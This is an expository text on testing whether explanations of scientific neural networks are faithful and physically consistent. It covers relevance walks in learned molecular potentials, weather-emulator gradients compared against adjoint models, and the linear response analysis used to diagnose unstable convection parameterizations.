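Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to graph networks under the name GNN-LRP. Ordinary LRP adds up all the relevance that reaches a bead on its way back through a layer, while GNN-LRP keeps it separate according to the route it took. For a network with two layers and one number per bead, the rule is:

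Rⱼₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Rᵢⱼₖ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of bead k in the top layer, zⱼₖ is what bead j contributes to bead k, and zₖ is everything that bead k receives. The sequence i → j → k is called a walk. A walk can stay at the same bead for a step, because each bead also passes on its own value.

Suppose three beads stand in a row, A–B–C, with A and C too far apart to exchange messages. Each bead starts with the value 1. In each layer, its new value is its old value plus half the value of each neighbour.

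| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The predicted energy is 8.5. To find the relevance of the walk A → B → C, we start from C's final value of 2.5. B supplied 1 of this, which is half of B's earlier value of 2. A had supplied 0.5 of that 2, or a quarter, so the walk's relevance is a quarter of 1, or 0.25. We then add up the relevances of all walks that visit the same beads.

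| Beads visited | Number of walks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One bead only | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 6 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 6 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0.5 |
| All | 17 | 8.5 |

Removing beads and running the network again gives the same split. Without C, A and B have an energy of 4.5, and two isolated beads have a total energy of 2, so V₂ is 2.5. The two approaches agree because this network is linear. In a real network they can differ, because the relevance of the A–B walks also depends on the surroundings of A and B.

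A walk through two layers can visit at most three different beads. Bonneau and colleagues used three layers, which allow four. This limit applies only to the walks, not to what the network can compute. Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* that even a one-layer network is more than a sum of pair terms, because each atom combines the messages from all its neighbours. A two-body contribution can therefore include some of a third bead's influence.

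The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* presents algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time.

### Methane and water

Bonneau and colleagues trained two architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net, on each liquid. The architectures differ in how finely they represent directions. Simulations with all four networks reproduced how often two molecules are a given distance apart.

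The two-body contributions looked much as a chemist would expect. At very short distances they were large and positive, which kept beads from overlapping. In water they fell below zero at around 3 Å (0.3 nanometres), the typical distance between neighbouring molecules. They then faded to zero at the cutoff because a cosine function built into the networks forces them to, so the fading is not a sign of learned physics.

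The three-body contributions were close to zero in methane but substantial in water. This fits the chemistry, because methane molecules attract each other weakly and in no particular direction, whereas water molecules form hydrogen bonds. In water, the contributions raised the energy when three molecules were very close together, probably correcting for pair terms that imposed too much structure. They lowered the energy most at angles of 50–60°, which Bonneau and colleagues associate with molecules sitting in the gaps of water's tetrahedral arrangement.

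They also checked this difference without using relevance, by fitting a conventional model with only pair terms to each liquid. This reproduced the angles between methane molecules but not those between water molecules, so one-bead water needs three-body terms regardless of what the networks learned.

The method also revealed a flaw in the PaiNN model of methane. Some triplets with two beads only 3.15 Å apart lowered the energy, although repulsion should dominate at that distance. Such triplets were very rare in the training data, and SO3Net did not show the effect. The simulations still looked normal because the two-body repulsion was about ten times stronger.

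### A protein and two mutations

The protein was NTL9, a 39-amino-acid fragment that folds into three strands with a helix packed against them. In the folded state, most pairs that lowered the energy were contacts that hold the strands and the helix together. One pair, the hydrophobic valine at position 3 and the charged glutamate at position 38, raised it. The interaction between these two side chains is also repulsive in Martini 3, a widely used coarse-grained model with conventional formulas. The strongest three-body contributions stabilised the helix and the overall fold.

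NTL9 can fold by two routes. Halfway along the first, the helix and the contacts between strands 1 and 3 contributed about as much to the learned energy as in the folded protein, while the contacts between strands 1 and 2 contributed less. In these structures, strands 1 and 2 had not yet paired correctly. On the second route, only strands 1 and 2 had paired. Earlier simulations had found the same two routes.

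In this model, a mutation only requires changing the type of one bead. Bonneau and colleagues replaced the isoleucine at position 4 with asparagine, which is about the same size but polar. This weakened the contacts between position 4 and hydrophobic amino acids in the neighbouring strands. They also replaced the leucine at position 30, which is tightly packed between the helix and the strands, with the larger phenylalanine. This destabilised the whole helix and contacts between strands 1 and 3 that did not involve the mutated bead.

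Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions matter for stability, so the results are plausible. But Bonneau and colleagues picked mutations they expected to be disruptive. A harmless mutation would have been a useful control to test whether the contributions stay the same when they should. The contributions also leave out the protein's energy from bonds, angles and overlaps, which fixed formulas handle instead of the network.

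### Testing whether the split is faithful

Relevance is conserved if the contributions of all walks add up to the predicted energy. Schnake and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method conserves it exactly for networks made of piecewise-linear functions without constant terms. The networks of Bonneau and colleagues use a smooth function called SiLU, for which the method is only approximate. The 2024 preprint, *Peering inside the black box*, described the results as energy contributions. The published version states that they do not add up to the total energy, and gives them in arbitrary units. Scientists can therefore safely compare contributions within a network, but not interpret one as an amount of energy in kilojoules.

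Conservation is a weak test of the explanation and does not test the model. In the three-bead example, assigning all 8.5 to bead A would also conserve relevance.

Schnake and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by rebuilding molecules atom by atom, starting with the atoms that the explanation ranked highest. They measured how quickly the output rose in SchNet, an early graph network for molecules. For energy, walks scored 10.47, attribution to single atoms 10.39 and a random order 8.00. The explanations therefore carry information about the network, but walks added little to what single atoms provided. Walks had a larger advantage for a molecule's dipole moment, which depends more on distant atoms. Half-built molecules are unphysical inputs, a weakness this test shares with masking.

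The walks themselves avoid this weakness, because GNN-LRP needs only the network's calculation for the complete, realistic arrangement. Bonneau and colleagues also tried the traditional approach of running the network on isolated pairs and triplets of beads, but the resulting terms were noisy and uninformative.

They take the agreement between PaiNN and SO3Net as a sign that both networks learned the same physics. The agreement is also mild evidence that the explanations are correct, since random errors would be unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. But the networks learned from the same data, and a systematic bias in the method would affect both. Other networks do not always agree. Esders and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to all-atom versions of SchNet and PaiNN, and found that bonded pairs of nitrogen atoms had the strongest interaction in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. The two networks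 could compute the energy differently, or at least one explanation could be wrong, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

Comparing an explanation with known chemistry mainly tests the model, and only if the explanation is faithful to the model. When water shows three-body terms and methane does not, the simplest conclusion is that both the network and the explanation are right. This is stronger evidence than a single plausible map, because the same method gave different results for two liquids that are known to differ.

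### Implausible interactions and unstable simulations

Esders and colleagues also tested whether explanations can reveal problems that the usual error scores miss. They trained two PaiNN networks on a 42-atom peptide. Both had three layers and a cutoff longer than the molecule, but only one had the cosine function that weakens messages over long distances. Their force errors were almost identical (0.163 and 0.159 kcal/mol/Å), but in the network without the cosine function, the walks showed interactions that grew stronger again at long distances, which makes no chemical sense.

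They then ran 30 simulations with each network. Of these, 29 remained stable with the cosine function and only 6 without it, although the network without it had a slightly lower force error. In another experiment, a five-layer network had interactions that differed more than 10,000-fold between pairs of atoms the same distance apart, and 11 of its 30 simulations failed. These results come from a handful of networks, some deliberately badly designed, but they are better evidence than a resemblance to textbook chemistry because the explanations identified a fault that also appeared in the networks' behaviour.

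Attraction between distant atoms should weaken as a power of the distance, such as r⁻⁶, but even in the stable networks it weakened exponentially when the cutoff was short. Esders and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, because the number of walks between two atoms falls exponentially with distance. Their measure of interaction strength also adds up walks, so it may exaggerate the effect.

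### Accurate energies with different splits

A network can predict the total energy accurately but split it into unphysical terms. Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained three potentials on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms and calculated each potential's many-body terms by removing atoms. In the reference quantum calculations, the terms alternated in sign and grew up to the eight-body term. In the MACE potential, the terms became small beyond four bodies, while in PET they kept oscillating. All three potentials had errors below 0.025 eV per atom for whole clusters, but about 0.325 eV for the smaller groups.

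Chong and colleagues explain that a cluster with atoms removed is very distorted and unlike anything in the training data. When they added the smaller groups to the training data, MACE and PET quickly learned the reference terms. With the full set of groups, MACE's error on whole clusters more than tripled, while PET's fell. Learning the correct split therefore does not necessarily improve a potential. Because the reference terms grow, the two-body and three-body terms alone can also summarize the energy poorly, even when they are correct.

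Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, used a network that calculates the energy as an explicit sum of terms for atoms and pairs. These terms give the split exactly, so it is faithful to the network by design. They compared this split with interacting quantum atoms (IQA), a slow quantum-chemical method that divides a molecule's energy in the same way.

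The network trained only on total energies and forces was about as accurate as an ordinary potential, but its atomic terms differed from the IQA values by an average of 12.3 eV and its pair terms by 4.6 eV. In one molecule, IQA assigned −13.8 and −19.4 eV to two carbon–nitrogen pairs, while the network assigned −0.5 and −0.6 eV. When the network was also trained on IQA's atomic terms, but not its pair terms, it assigned these pairs −12.6 and −17.2 eV, and its pair terms overall had a correlation of 0.93 with IQA's. Force errors hardly changed. The network still predicted attraction between many pairs that repel, especially pairs of oxygen atoms.

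An earlier, more encouraging study by Hattori and colleagues, published in July 2026, found that the pair terms in a similar network trained without any pair energies behaved much like the energies needed to break chemical bonds. The two findings are compatible, because a molecule's total energy is well defined but its division among atoms and pairs depends on a convention. A mismatch with IQA therefore shows that the network divides the energy differently, but does not necessarily mean that its physics is wrong.

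## Forecast emulators: comparing learned sensitivities with those of the equations

Once a scientist has chosen a simulation, a starting state and a forecast quantity, the equations determine how much that quantity changes per small change in each input. These sensitivities do not depend on a convention, as the division of a molecule's energy does, or on a reference input, as attributions do. Meteorologists have long calculated them with adjoint models, so they have independent values to compare with an emulator's gradients.

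### What an adjoint model computes

Suppose a simulation turns today's state x₀ into a later state xₙ in n steps, and a forecaster cares about one number J calculated from xₙ, such as the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay. To find out what J depends on, she could change one input at a time and rerun the simulation, but a million inputs would require a million extra runs. An adjoint model calculates the sensitivity of J to every input in one backward run. Errico's *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (1997) lists data assimilation, parameter estimation and stability analysis among the uses of adjoint models.

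The derivation starts from a linearized simulation, called the tangent linear model. For small changes, step k acts like multiplication by a matrix Lₖ, which contains the sensitivity of every number in the new state to every number in the old one. A small change δx₀ therefore becomes

δxₙ ≈ Lₙ … L₂ L₁ · δx₀

The adjoint model applies the transposed matrices in reverse order:

∂J/∂x₀ = L₁ᵀ L₂ᵀ … Lₙᵀ · ∂J/∂xₙ

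Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns. This reverses the roles of inputs and outputs, and also the order of time, as Vonich and Hakim (2024) explain in *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. The calculation starts with the sensitivity of J to the final state and works back to its sensitivity to the initial state.

The result holds only for small changes. If a toy simulation starts from x₀ = 1 and squares the number three times, the slope of each step is 2, so the sensitivity of the final number to x₀ is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

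| Change in x₀ | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24.6 |

The slopes change with the state, so the discrepancy grows with every step. In the atmosphere, where small differences grow quickly, adjoint sensitivities are usually reliable for a few days at most. Adjoint models are also laborious to write. Vonich and Hakim note that programmers have to code them explicitly and decide how to treat processes that switch on and off, such as rain.

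### Backpropagation through a forecast

Neural networks come with the equivalent of an adjoint model. Training uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back through every layer to find the gradient for each weight. The same procedure can also compute gradients for the inputs. For a 36-hour forecast by an emulator with six-hour steps, it evaluates the adjoint formula with n = 6, using the network's derivatives instead of the simulation's. The result is the emulator's sensitivity, which may differ from the atmosphere's.

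A gradient is a linear approximation around one state, whichever model it comes from. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) is therefore misleading when it says that sensitivities obtained this way are not constrained by linearity assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) adds that such gradients do not remove the limits set by chaos. Emulator gradients do have practical advantages. Baño-Medina and colleagues needed only minutes on one ordinary processor, and an emulator's gradient automatically includes the effects of clouds and rain, which some adjoint models leave out. It also takes little computing to change the initial state slightly, recalculate the gradient at the new state and repeat, which does take nonlinearity into account.

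Comparing an emulator's gradients with those from an adjoint model tests whether the emulator is physically consistent. Rerunning the emulator with a perturbed input tests whether its gradients correctly predict how its output changes.

### Storm Xynthia

Baño-Medina and colleagues compared an emulator with an adjoint model for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Their emulator, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), learned from ERA5 to predict 73 variables on a grid of 0.25 degrees. They chose J as the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours into the forecast:

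J = ½ · Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) / N

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the eastward and northward wind at grid point i, and N is the number of points. The reference came from a 2014 study in which James Doyle and others applied the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional weather model, to the same storm.

The maps were very similar. In both, the wind energy depended most on moisture in a narrow filament stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, inside an atmospheric river. Both showed negative sensitivities on either side of the filament, so a sharper moisture contrast would have strengthened the storm. SFNO also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to northward wind. Lengthening the forecast from 24 to 48 hours moved the sensitive areas west, as expected in a region where weather travels east.

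Baño-Medina and colleagues then added a disturbance shaped like the gradient to the initial state, scaled to typical measurement errors of about 1°C and 1 m/s. This raised the forecast kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and subtracting the disturbance lowered it by about as much. The same disturbance placed 20 degrees farther west barely changed the forecast, so its position mattered as well as its size.

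But some of SFNO's sensitivities differed from those of COAMPS. SFNO's wind energy depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. It was especially sensitive to geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which COAMPS does not use as a separate input. This reliance on one of several correlated inputs may be why adding moisture changed the surface pressure less in SFNO than in COAMPS.

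The comparison was by eye because the two models had different inputs, grids and starting data. SFNO's training data also included Xynthia, although it made up only about 0.01% of the samples. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.7 between the sensitivities of emulators and adjoint models in more than 100 cases, with forecasts of around 48 hours. This is well above chance, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

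### A disturbance that stayed in place

The results were worse when researchers at NOAA examined GraphCast. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) first confirmed that they had computed GraphCast's derivatives correctly. They changed the initial state slightly and compared GraphCast's actual response at each point with the response predicted from the derivatives. The slope of the relationship was 1.0 for temperature and 0.997 for humidity.

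They then changed the eastward wind at one point in the jet stream, about 10 kilometres up, and looked at the result six hours later. In MPAS-A, a physics-based model, the disturbance had moved downstream. GraphCast also produced a wave downstream, but the strongest response was still at the original point. A jet of 50 m/s carries air roughly 1,000 kilometres in six hours, so most of the disturbance should have left that point.

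The backward calculation had the same fault. In GraphCast, the temperature at a point was sensitive to the temperature six hours earlier at that point but not elsewhere, while the MPAS-A adjoint showed a wave-like pattern of sensitivity upstream. GraphCast was about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A, mainly at heights where the air holds almost no water vapour. Humidity there may vary too little for GraphCast to learn from, as with the satellite emulator of Howard and colleagues.

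The MPAS-A adjoint is an imperfect reference because it omits clouds and convection. This omission could explain some of the difference in humidity, but it is less likely to explain the disturbance that stayed in place. That disturbance resembles the spike that Stiller and colleagues found in an emulator of a constant wind and traced to shortcut connections. Many weather emulators likewise predict a change and add it to the current state, so a disturbance persists unless the network learns to cancel it. NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of motion conventionally, showed sensible patterns upstream but noise at several heights, probably from its neural networks.

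Tian and colleagues tested a single date and location, while the Xynthia study used a different emulator and averaged J over some 500 grid points, which probably smoothed out much of the noise. The two findings are therefore compatible. But neither study can separate the emulator's errors from the other differences between the models, and neither shows how sensitivities relate to forecast skill.

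### Four emulators of convection

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) solved both problems by training several emulators on a simulation whose adjoint they also had. They chose Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above rises in warm plumes and sinks as it cools. They used 50 two-dimensional simulations for training and 20 for testing, all on a grid of 128 by 64 points.

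The four emulators had the same training data, error measure and optimiser. FNO and AFNO represent the flow as a sum of waves. Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, in which a network learns how strongly each part of the flow should influence the others. Swin applies attention within small windows that shift between layers, while IFactFormer-RB applies it along one grid axis at a time.

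All four forecast well. Over 100 steps, the mean relative error stayed below about 0.12 for every emulator and below 0.06 for IFactFormer-RB. Chen and colleagues then chose J as the average temperature in a small region after 20 steps, and calculated its sensitivity to the temperature and velocity at each earlier step. They compared an emulator's sensitivities ĝ with the adjoint's sensitivities g by two measures:

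relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

cosine similarity = ⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖ · ‖g‖)

The relative error includes errors in magnitude. The cosine similarity compares only the patterns, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Emulator | Rank by forecast error | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
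| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

A map of zeros would have a relative error of exactly 1, and three of the four emulators did worse than that. An error close to 2 also means that the sensitivities were too large, since a map with the right overall size and a positive cosine similarity cannot have an error above 1.4.

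In the adjoint's map, the temperature sensitivity forms a continuous band beside a plume that later enters the target region. Swin's map instead has scattered patches of both signs, with exaggerated values near the target and little sensitivity along most of the plume's path. Swin's overall forecast error did not reveal this problem. A separate check on the total heat carried by the flow did reveal a weakness, because Swin eventually did worse than AFNO, but it could not show which inputs Swin was misusing. The differences between emulators persisted with other target regions and longer forecasts.

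Chen and colleagues confirmed that the gradients accurately described how the emulators respond to disturbances. They added disturbances of various sizes to the initial state and ran the emulators and the simulation forward. Each emulator's response closely followed the one its gradient predicted, but differed from the simulation's by much more than nonlinearity could explain. The errors in the gradients therefore reflected errors in the emulators' physics. IFactFormer-RB was again the best and Swin the worst.

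An emulator can make accurate forecasts and still have the wrong sensitivities. Suppose the true output is x₁, and a second input x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. An emulator that computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ makes no errors on this data, but its sensitivities are 5 and −4 instead of 1 and 0. A flow described by nearly 25,000 input values has many such correlations, and training on forecast error alone constrains the response to a disturbance only indirectly. Penny argued in workshop slides that the same training that blurs weather forecasts also suppresses the emulator's response to the small disturbances that would make outcomes diverge.

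Chen and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters, for example that Swin's windows break up long-range connections. They have not tested this by changing one component at a time, and the emulators may also differ in size or in how well training worked. The experiment covers one fluid at one heating strength, so the scores are weak evidence of which architecture would do best for weather. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that an accurate forecaster must have accurate sensitivities, and it agrees with what Higgs and colleagues found for the Lorenz equations.

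### El Niño without an adjoint

Most emulators have no matching adjoint, so Chen and colleagues tried indirect checks on CTEFNet, an emulator that forecasts El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It was trained mainly on simulations from 18 climate models. Given 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields, it predicts the Niño 3.4 index, a measure of sea surface temperature in the central Pacific, for the next 24 months. Its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead. The researchers calculated the gradient of the index for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and averaged the resulting maps.

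They first checked whether the pattern was consistent across events. They kept only grid points where the average differed significantly from zero, and the pattern remained when they left out the extreme events of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 one at a time. No single event therefore produced the pattern, but an emulator that made the same mistake every time would also pass these checks.

They also disturbed sea surface temperature and wind in three regions, and CTEFNet's response closely matched the prediction from the gradient. This match is good evidence of faithfulness but not of physical consistency, since all four convection emulators, including Swin, passed the equivalent test.

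Only a comparison with known physics addresses the second question. About nine months before the target period, the predicted index became sensitive to warming in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warming in the east weakens the trade winds and so lets more warm water flow east. Cooling in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the index, and cooling in the Indian Ocean did so closer to the peak. Climate scientists have proposed mechanisms for both links.

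This agreement is encouraging, particularly because the timing fits as well as the locations. But researchers have described so many remote influences on El Niño that they could probably have found a mechanism for other patterns too. The emulator could also be using Atlantic temperatures to predict El Niño without having learned that they help cause it. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation. A stronger test would be to cool the Atlantic in one of the climate models that supplied the training data and compare the response with CTEFNet's.

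### How scientists already use these gradients

A faithful gradient is enough for studying why an emulator's forecast failed, because this requires the emulator's own sensitivities, whether or not they are physically correct. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) uses these sensitivities to estimate how each observation affected the forecast error of GraphDOP, an emulator that forecasts directly from observations. Sensitivities used to draw conclusions about the atmosphere must also be physically consistent.

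Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, calculated the gradient of the forecast error in their emulator ConvCastNet. To check it, they replaced the predicted weather in one part of the atmosphere with the true weather from ERA5 during the forecast and measured how much the forecast improved elsewhere. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere considerably improved mid-latitude forecasts, while correcting the tropics had almost no effect. The gradients also showed little influence from the tropics. These results describe ConvCastNet, which has a coarse 3-degree grid, and do not establish that the tropics matter little for real weather. Earlier studies had found that errors spread from the tropics to the mid-latitudes.

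Other researchers use gradients to search for a better initial state. They repeatedly take a small step that reduces the forecast error E:

x₀ ← x₀ − η · ∂E/∂x₀

where η sets the size of the step. With GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim, in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, reduced the ten-day forecast error for that heatwave by more than 90%. The new initial state may be closer to the truth, or it may contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same technique to tell these apart.

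Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, instead used NeuralGCM to search for initial states that would have made the same heatwave worse, taking 75 steps and penalizing large changes. The resulting heatwave was up to 3.7°C hotter than the worst in an ensemble of 75 ordinary runs, with a stronger version of the stationary high-pressure system that had caused the real one. The changes to the initial temperature reached 5°C, which is within the spread of the ensemble but well above typical measurement errors. Such a search also tends to find states to which the emulator responds too strongly. NeuralGCM's conventional solver for the equations of motion offers some protection against this, but running the same initial states in an independent physics-based model would be a more convincing check.

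Doyle and Lloveras want to use GraphCast's gradients to decide where research aircraft should take measurements. For Storm Pedro in February 2026, they traced the error of a five-day forecast back to disturbances upstream along the jet stream, and they consider such sensitivities valid for ten days or more. But the gradients may remain valid for so long partly because emulators underestimate how fast small errors grow. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the emulators they tested reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no faster growth of tiny disturbances, and in the others the faster growth came only from numerical noise.

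Gradients are also replacing slow climate experiments. To find out how the Earth's energy balance depends on where the ocean warms, climate scientists usually warm one patch of ocean at a time in a physics-based model, which can take weeks on a supercomputer. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) calculated this dependence in hours on a graphics processor, using gradients of cBottle, an emulator that gradually transforms random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere for a given date and pattern of sea surface temperatures. The transformation takes many passes through the network, so ordinary backpropagation would be impractical. They instead obtained the gradients by solving an adjoint equation for the whole transformation.

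The gradients predicted changes in cBottle's output well, with a typical error of 0.47 W/m² for the global energy balance. In the Pacific, however, the sensitivities were 10 to 100 times as large as those of physics-based models. Dobra and colleagues suggest that cBottle may rely heavily on the date, which varies with sea surface temperature. They also caution that cBottle may not produce realistic atmospheres for oceans much warmer than those in its training data, which is the case that matters for climate change.

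## Emulated convection and turbulence inside larger models

cBottle's exaggerated sensitivities do not affect the ocean temperatures it receives as input. But a network used as a parameterization influences its own later inputs, so a wrong response to a small disturbance can compound until the simulation crashes.

### Stored data and coupled runs

A climate model keeps one value of each quantity per grid cell, and a cell may be 100 km wide. Suppose that air in half of a cell rises at 1 m/s and carries 12 grams of water vapour per kilogram, while air in the other half sinks at 1 m/s and carries 8 grams. The average vertical speed is zero, so the model calculates that no vapour moves upward. But the average of speed times humidity is (12 − 8)/2 = 2, which means that the cell is moistening the air above it. This missing part is the subgrid flux:

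F = mean(w·q) − mean(w)·mean(q)

Here w is the vertical speed and q the humidity. A parameterization has to use only the cell averages to estimate F or the heating and moistening that result from it. To train a network for this, researchers run a simulation fine enough to resolve individual storms, average it onto the coarse grid and calculate F for each cell.

They can then test the network offline, on stored data it has not seen, or online (also called coupled), by running the climate model with the network in it. The results can differ enormously. Suppose a small excess of humidity should decay at a rate of 0.5 per day, but the network makes it grow at that rate. The mistake hardly affects the offline score because excesses in the stored data are small. After ten days of a coupled run, however, the excess is 150 times its original size, when it should have shrunk to 1/150. By then the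 simulated atmosphere may be unlike anything in the training data, and nothing limits the heating that the network predicts.

Offline scores still give some indication of how an emulator will perform in coupled runs. The network in *climt-paraformer* (2026) uses earlier states of the atmosphere to emulate a convection scheme, and the version with the longest memory did worst both offline and in coupled runs. But some other coupled runs crashed because small biases built up unnoticed until the simulation passed a stability threshold.

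In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) wanted to determine whether a network would crash an atmospheric model before coupling the two. Their networks predict heating and moistening at every height in a column of air, mainly from its temperature and humidity. One network, trained on 80 days of a simulation with a 4 km grid, crashed its host model after six days. Two others were trained on output from a climate model with a small storm simulation inside each grid cell. They had the same architecture, but "NN-stable" ran for years and "NN-unstable" crashed every run within about two weeks. NN-unstable had been tuned less, and its training data came from larger storm simulations.

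An ordinary check of the meteorology did not explain the crashes. Networks from both sources predicted much more rain when the middle of the atmosphere was moist, as in observations. NN-unstable predicted too much heating and moistening in very moist, unstable air, but such a bias does not indicate whether a disturbance will grow.

### The linear response function

Brenowitz and colleagues therefore calculated how each network responds to small changes at each height. They arranged these sensitivities in a matrix called the linear response function. If s is a profile of small changes in warmth (strictly, in static energy, which also includes the energy of height) and q a profile of small changes in humidity, the changes in heating Q₁ and moistening Q₂ are:

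Q₁ = M_ss·s + M_sq·q

Q₂ = M_qs·s + M_qq·q

Each M is a block of the matrix. One entry of M_sq, for example, gives the extra heating at 5 km per unit of extra humidity at 1 km. With two variables at 34 heights, the whole matrix has 68 rows and 68 columns. Backpropagation computes all the entries, so the matrix accurately describes how the network responds to small changes around the chosen state.

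Atmospheric scientists had used such matrices for years to study convection, usually by disturbing a storm simulation and recording its response. But a matrix for a single column leaves out the wind. Heating makes air rise, the rising air cools and carries moisture upward, and both effects change the network's next input. Networks that worked well in single-column simulations had crashed three-dimensional models.

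### Coupling the matrix to gravity waves

The researchers suspected gravity waves, the fastest waves in large-scale atmospheric dynamics. They arise when air in a stable atmosphere moves up or down and buoyancy pushes it back. Following a 2018 study by Zhiming Kuang, Brenowitz and colleagues combined the matrix with a simplified set of equations for these waves:

∂q/∂t = −w · dq̄/dz + Q₂

∂s/∂t = −w · ds̄/dz + Q₁

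∂w/∂t = k²·G·s − d·w

The terms with q̄ and s̄, the average profiles of humidity and static energy, describe how rising air carries the properties of the air below upward. G converts a profile of warmth into an upward push, k sets the horizontal wavelength (2π/k), and d is a drag of 0.2 per day. The equations leave out the Earth's rotation and any background wind.

All three equations are linear, so a computer can combine them into one matrix and find its eigenvalues λ. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that changes over time as e^(λt). The real part of λ is the pattern's growth rate, and the imaginary part divided by −k is its phase speed, the speed at which the crests travel.

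A version with a single height and no moisture shows how the network affects the growth of a wave. Let ∂s/∂t = m·s − a·w and ∂w/∂t = b·s − d·w, where m is the network's response to warmth, s. If a and b are large enough for the air to oscillate, the growth rate is (m − d)/2. The wave decays if the network cools warm air (m < 0). If the network heats warm air further, with m = 1.2 per day and d = 0.2 per day, the wave grows at 0.5 per day and doubles in size every 33 hours.

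For the network that had crashed after six days, the full calculation produced many growing waves with speeds of 10–25 m/s. One longer wave moved at 44 m/s and grew more than threefold per day, with a vertical structure unlike that of any known type of organised convection.

An earlier look at the response matrix had suggested a cause. Storms carry water high into the atmosphere, so humidity there is a good sign of rain in the stored data, and the network could use it as if it caused the rain. In 2019, Brenowitz and Bretherton had retrained the network without temperature and humidity from the upper atmosphere, and the coupled model stopped crashing. With the wave calculation, the researchers could examine the two inputs separately by setting the corresponding matrix entries to zero.

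| Upper-atmosphere inputs kept | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Coupled model |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing only one of the inputs apparently would not have been enough. Stationary growing patterns remained in all four versions, including the stable one, so Brenowitz and colleagues concluded that only growing waves faster than about 5 m/s are dangerous. They based this threshold on very few networks, and only two of the four versions had a coupled run for comparison.

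### NN-stable, NN-unstable and added noise

NN-unstable still crashed after about three days without the upper-atmosphere inputs. The response matrix was also harder to use for networks of this type because their gradients were noisy. Even for NN-stable, the noise made the wave calculation produce growing waves that travelled faster than 300 m/s, which would have wrongly suggested that the network was unstable.

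The researchers therefore averaged the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, much as SmoothGrad does for attribution maps, and called this input regularisation. With 1% noise, NN-stable had a few slowly growing patterns, while NN-unstable had many waves that moved at 5–20 m/s and grew at about 1 per day. The most dangerous waves disappeared at around 16% noise, and by 25% the growth rate for NN-unstable had fallen to about 0.001 per day.

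They tested the wave calculation's prediction in the climate model. In every grid column, they replaced NN-unstable's single output with the average of 128 outputs from noisy inputs. They tried five noise levels, each from four starting dates. With 15% noise or less, every run failed within 21 days. With 20%, the runs lasted considerably longer, as predicted.

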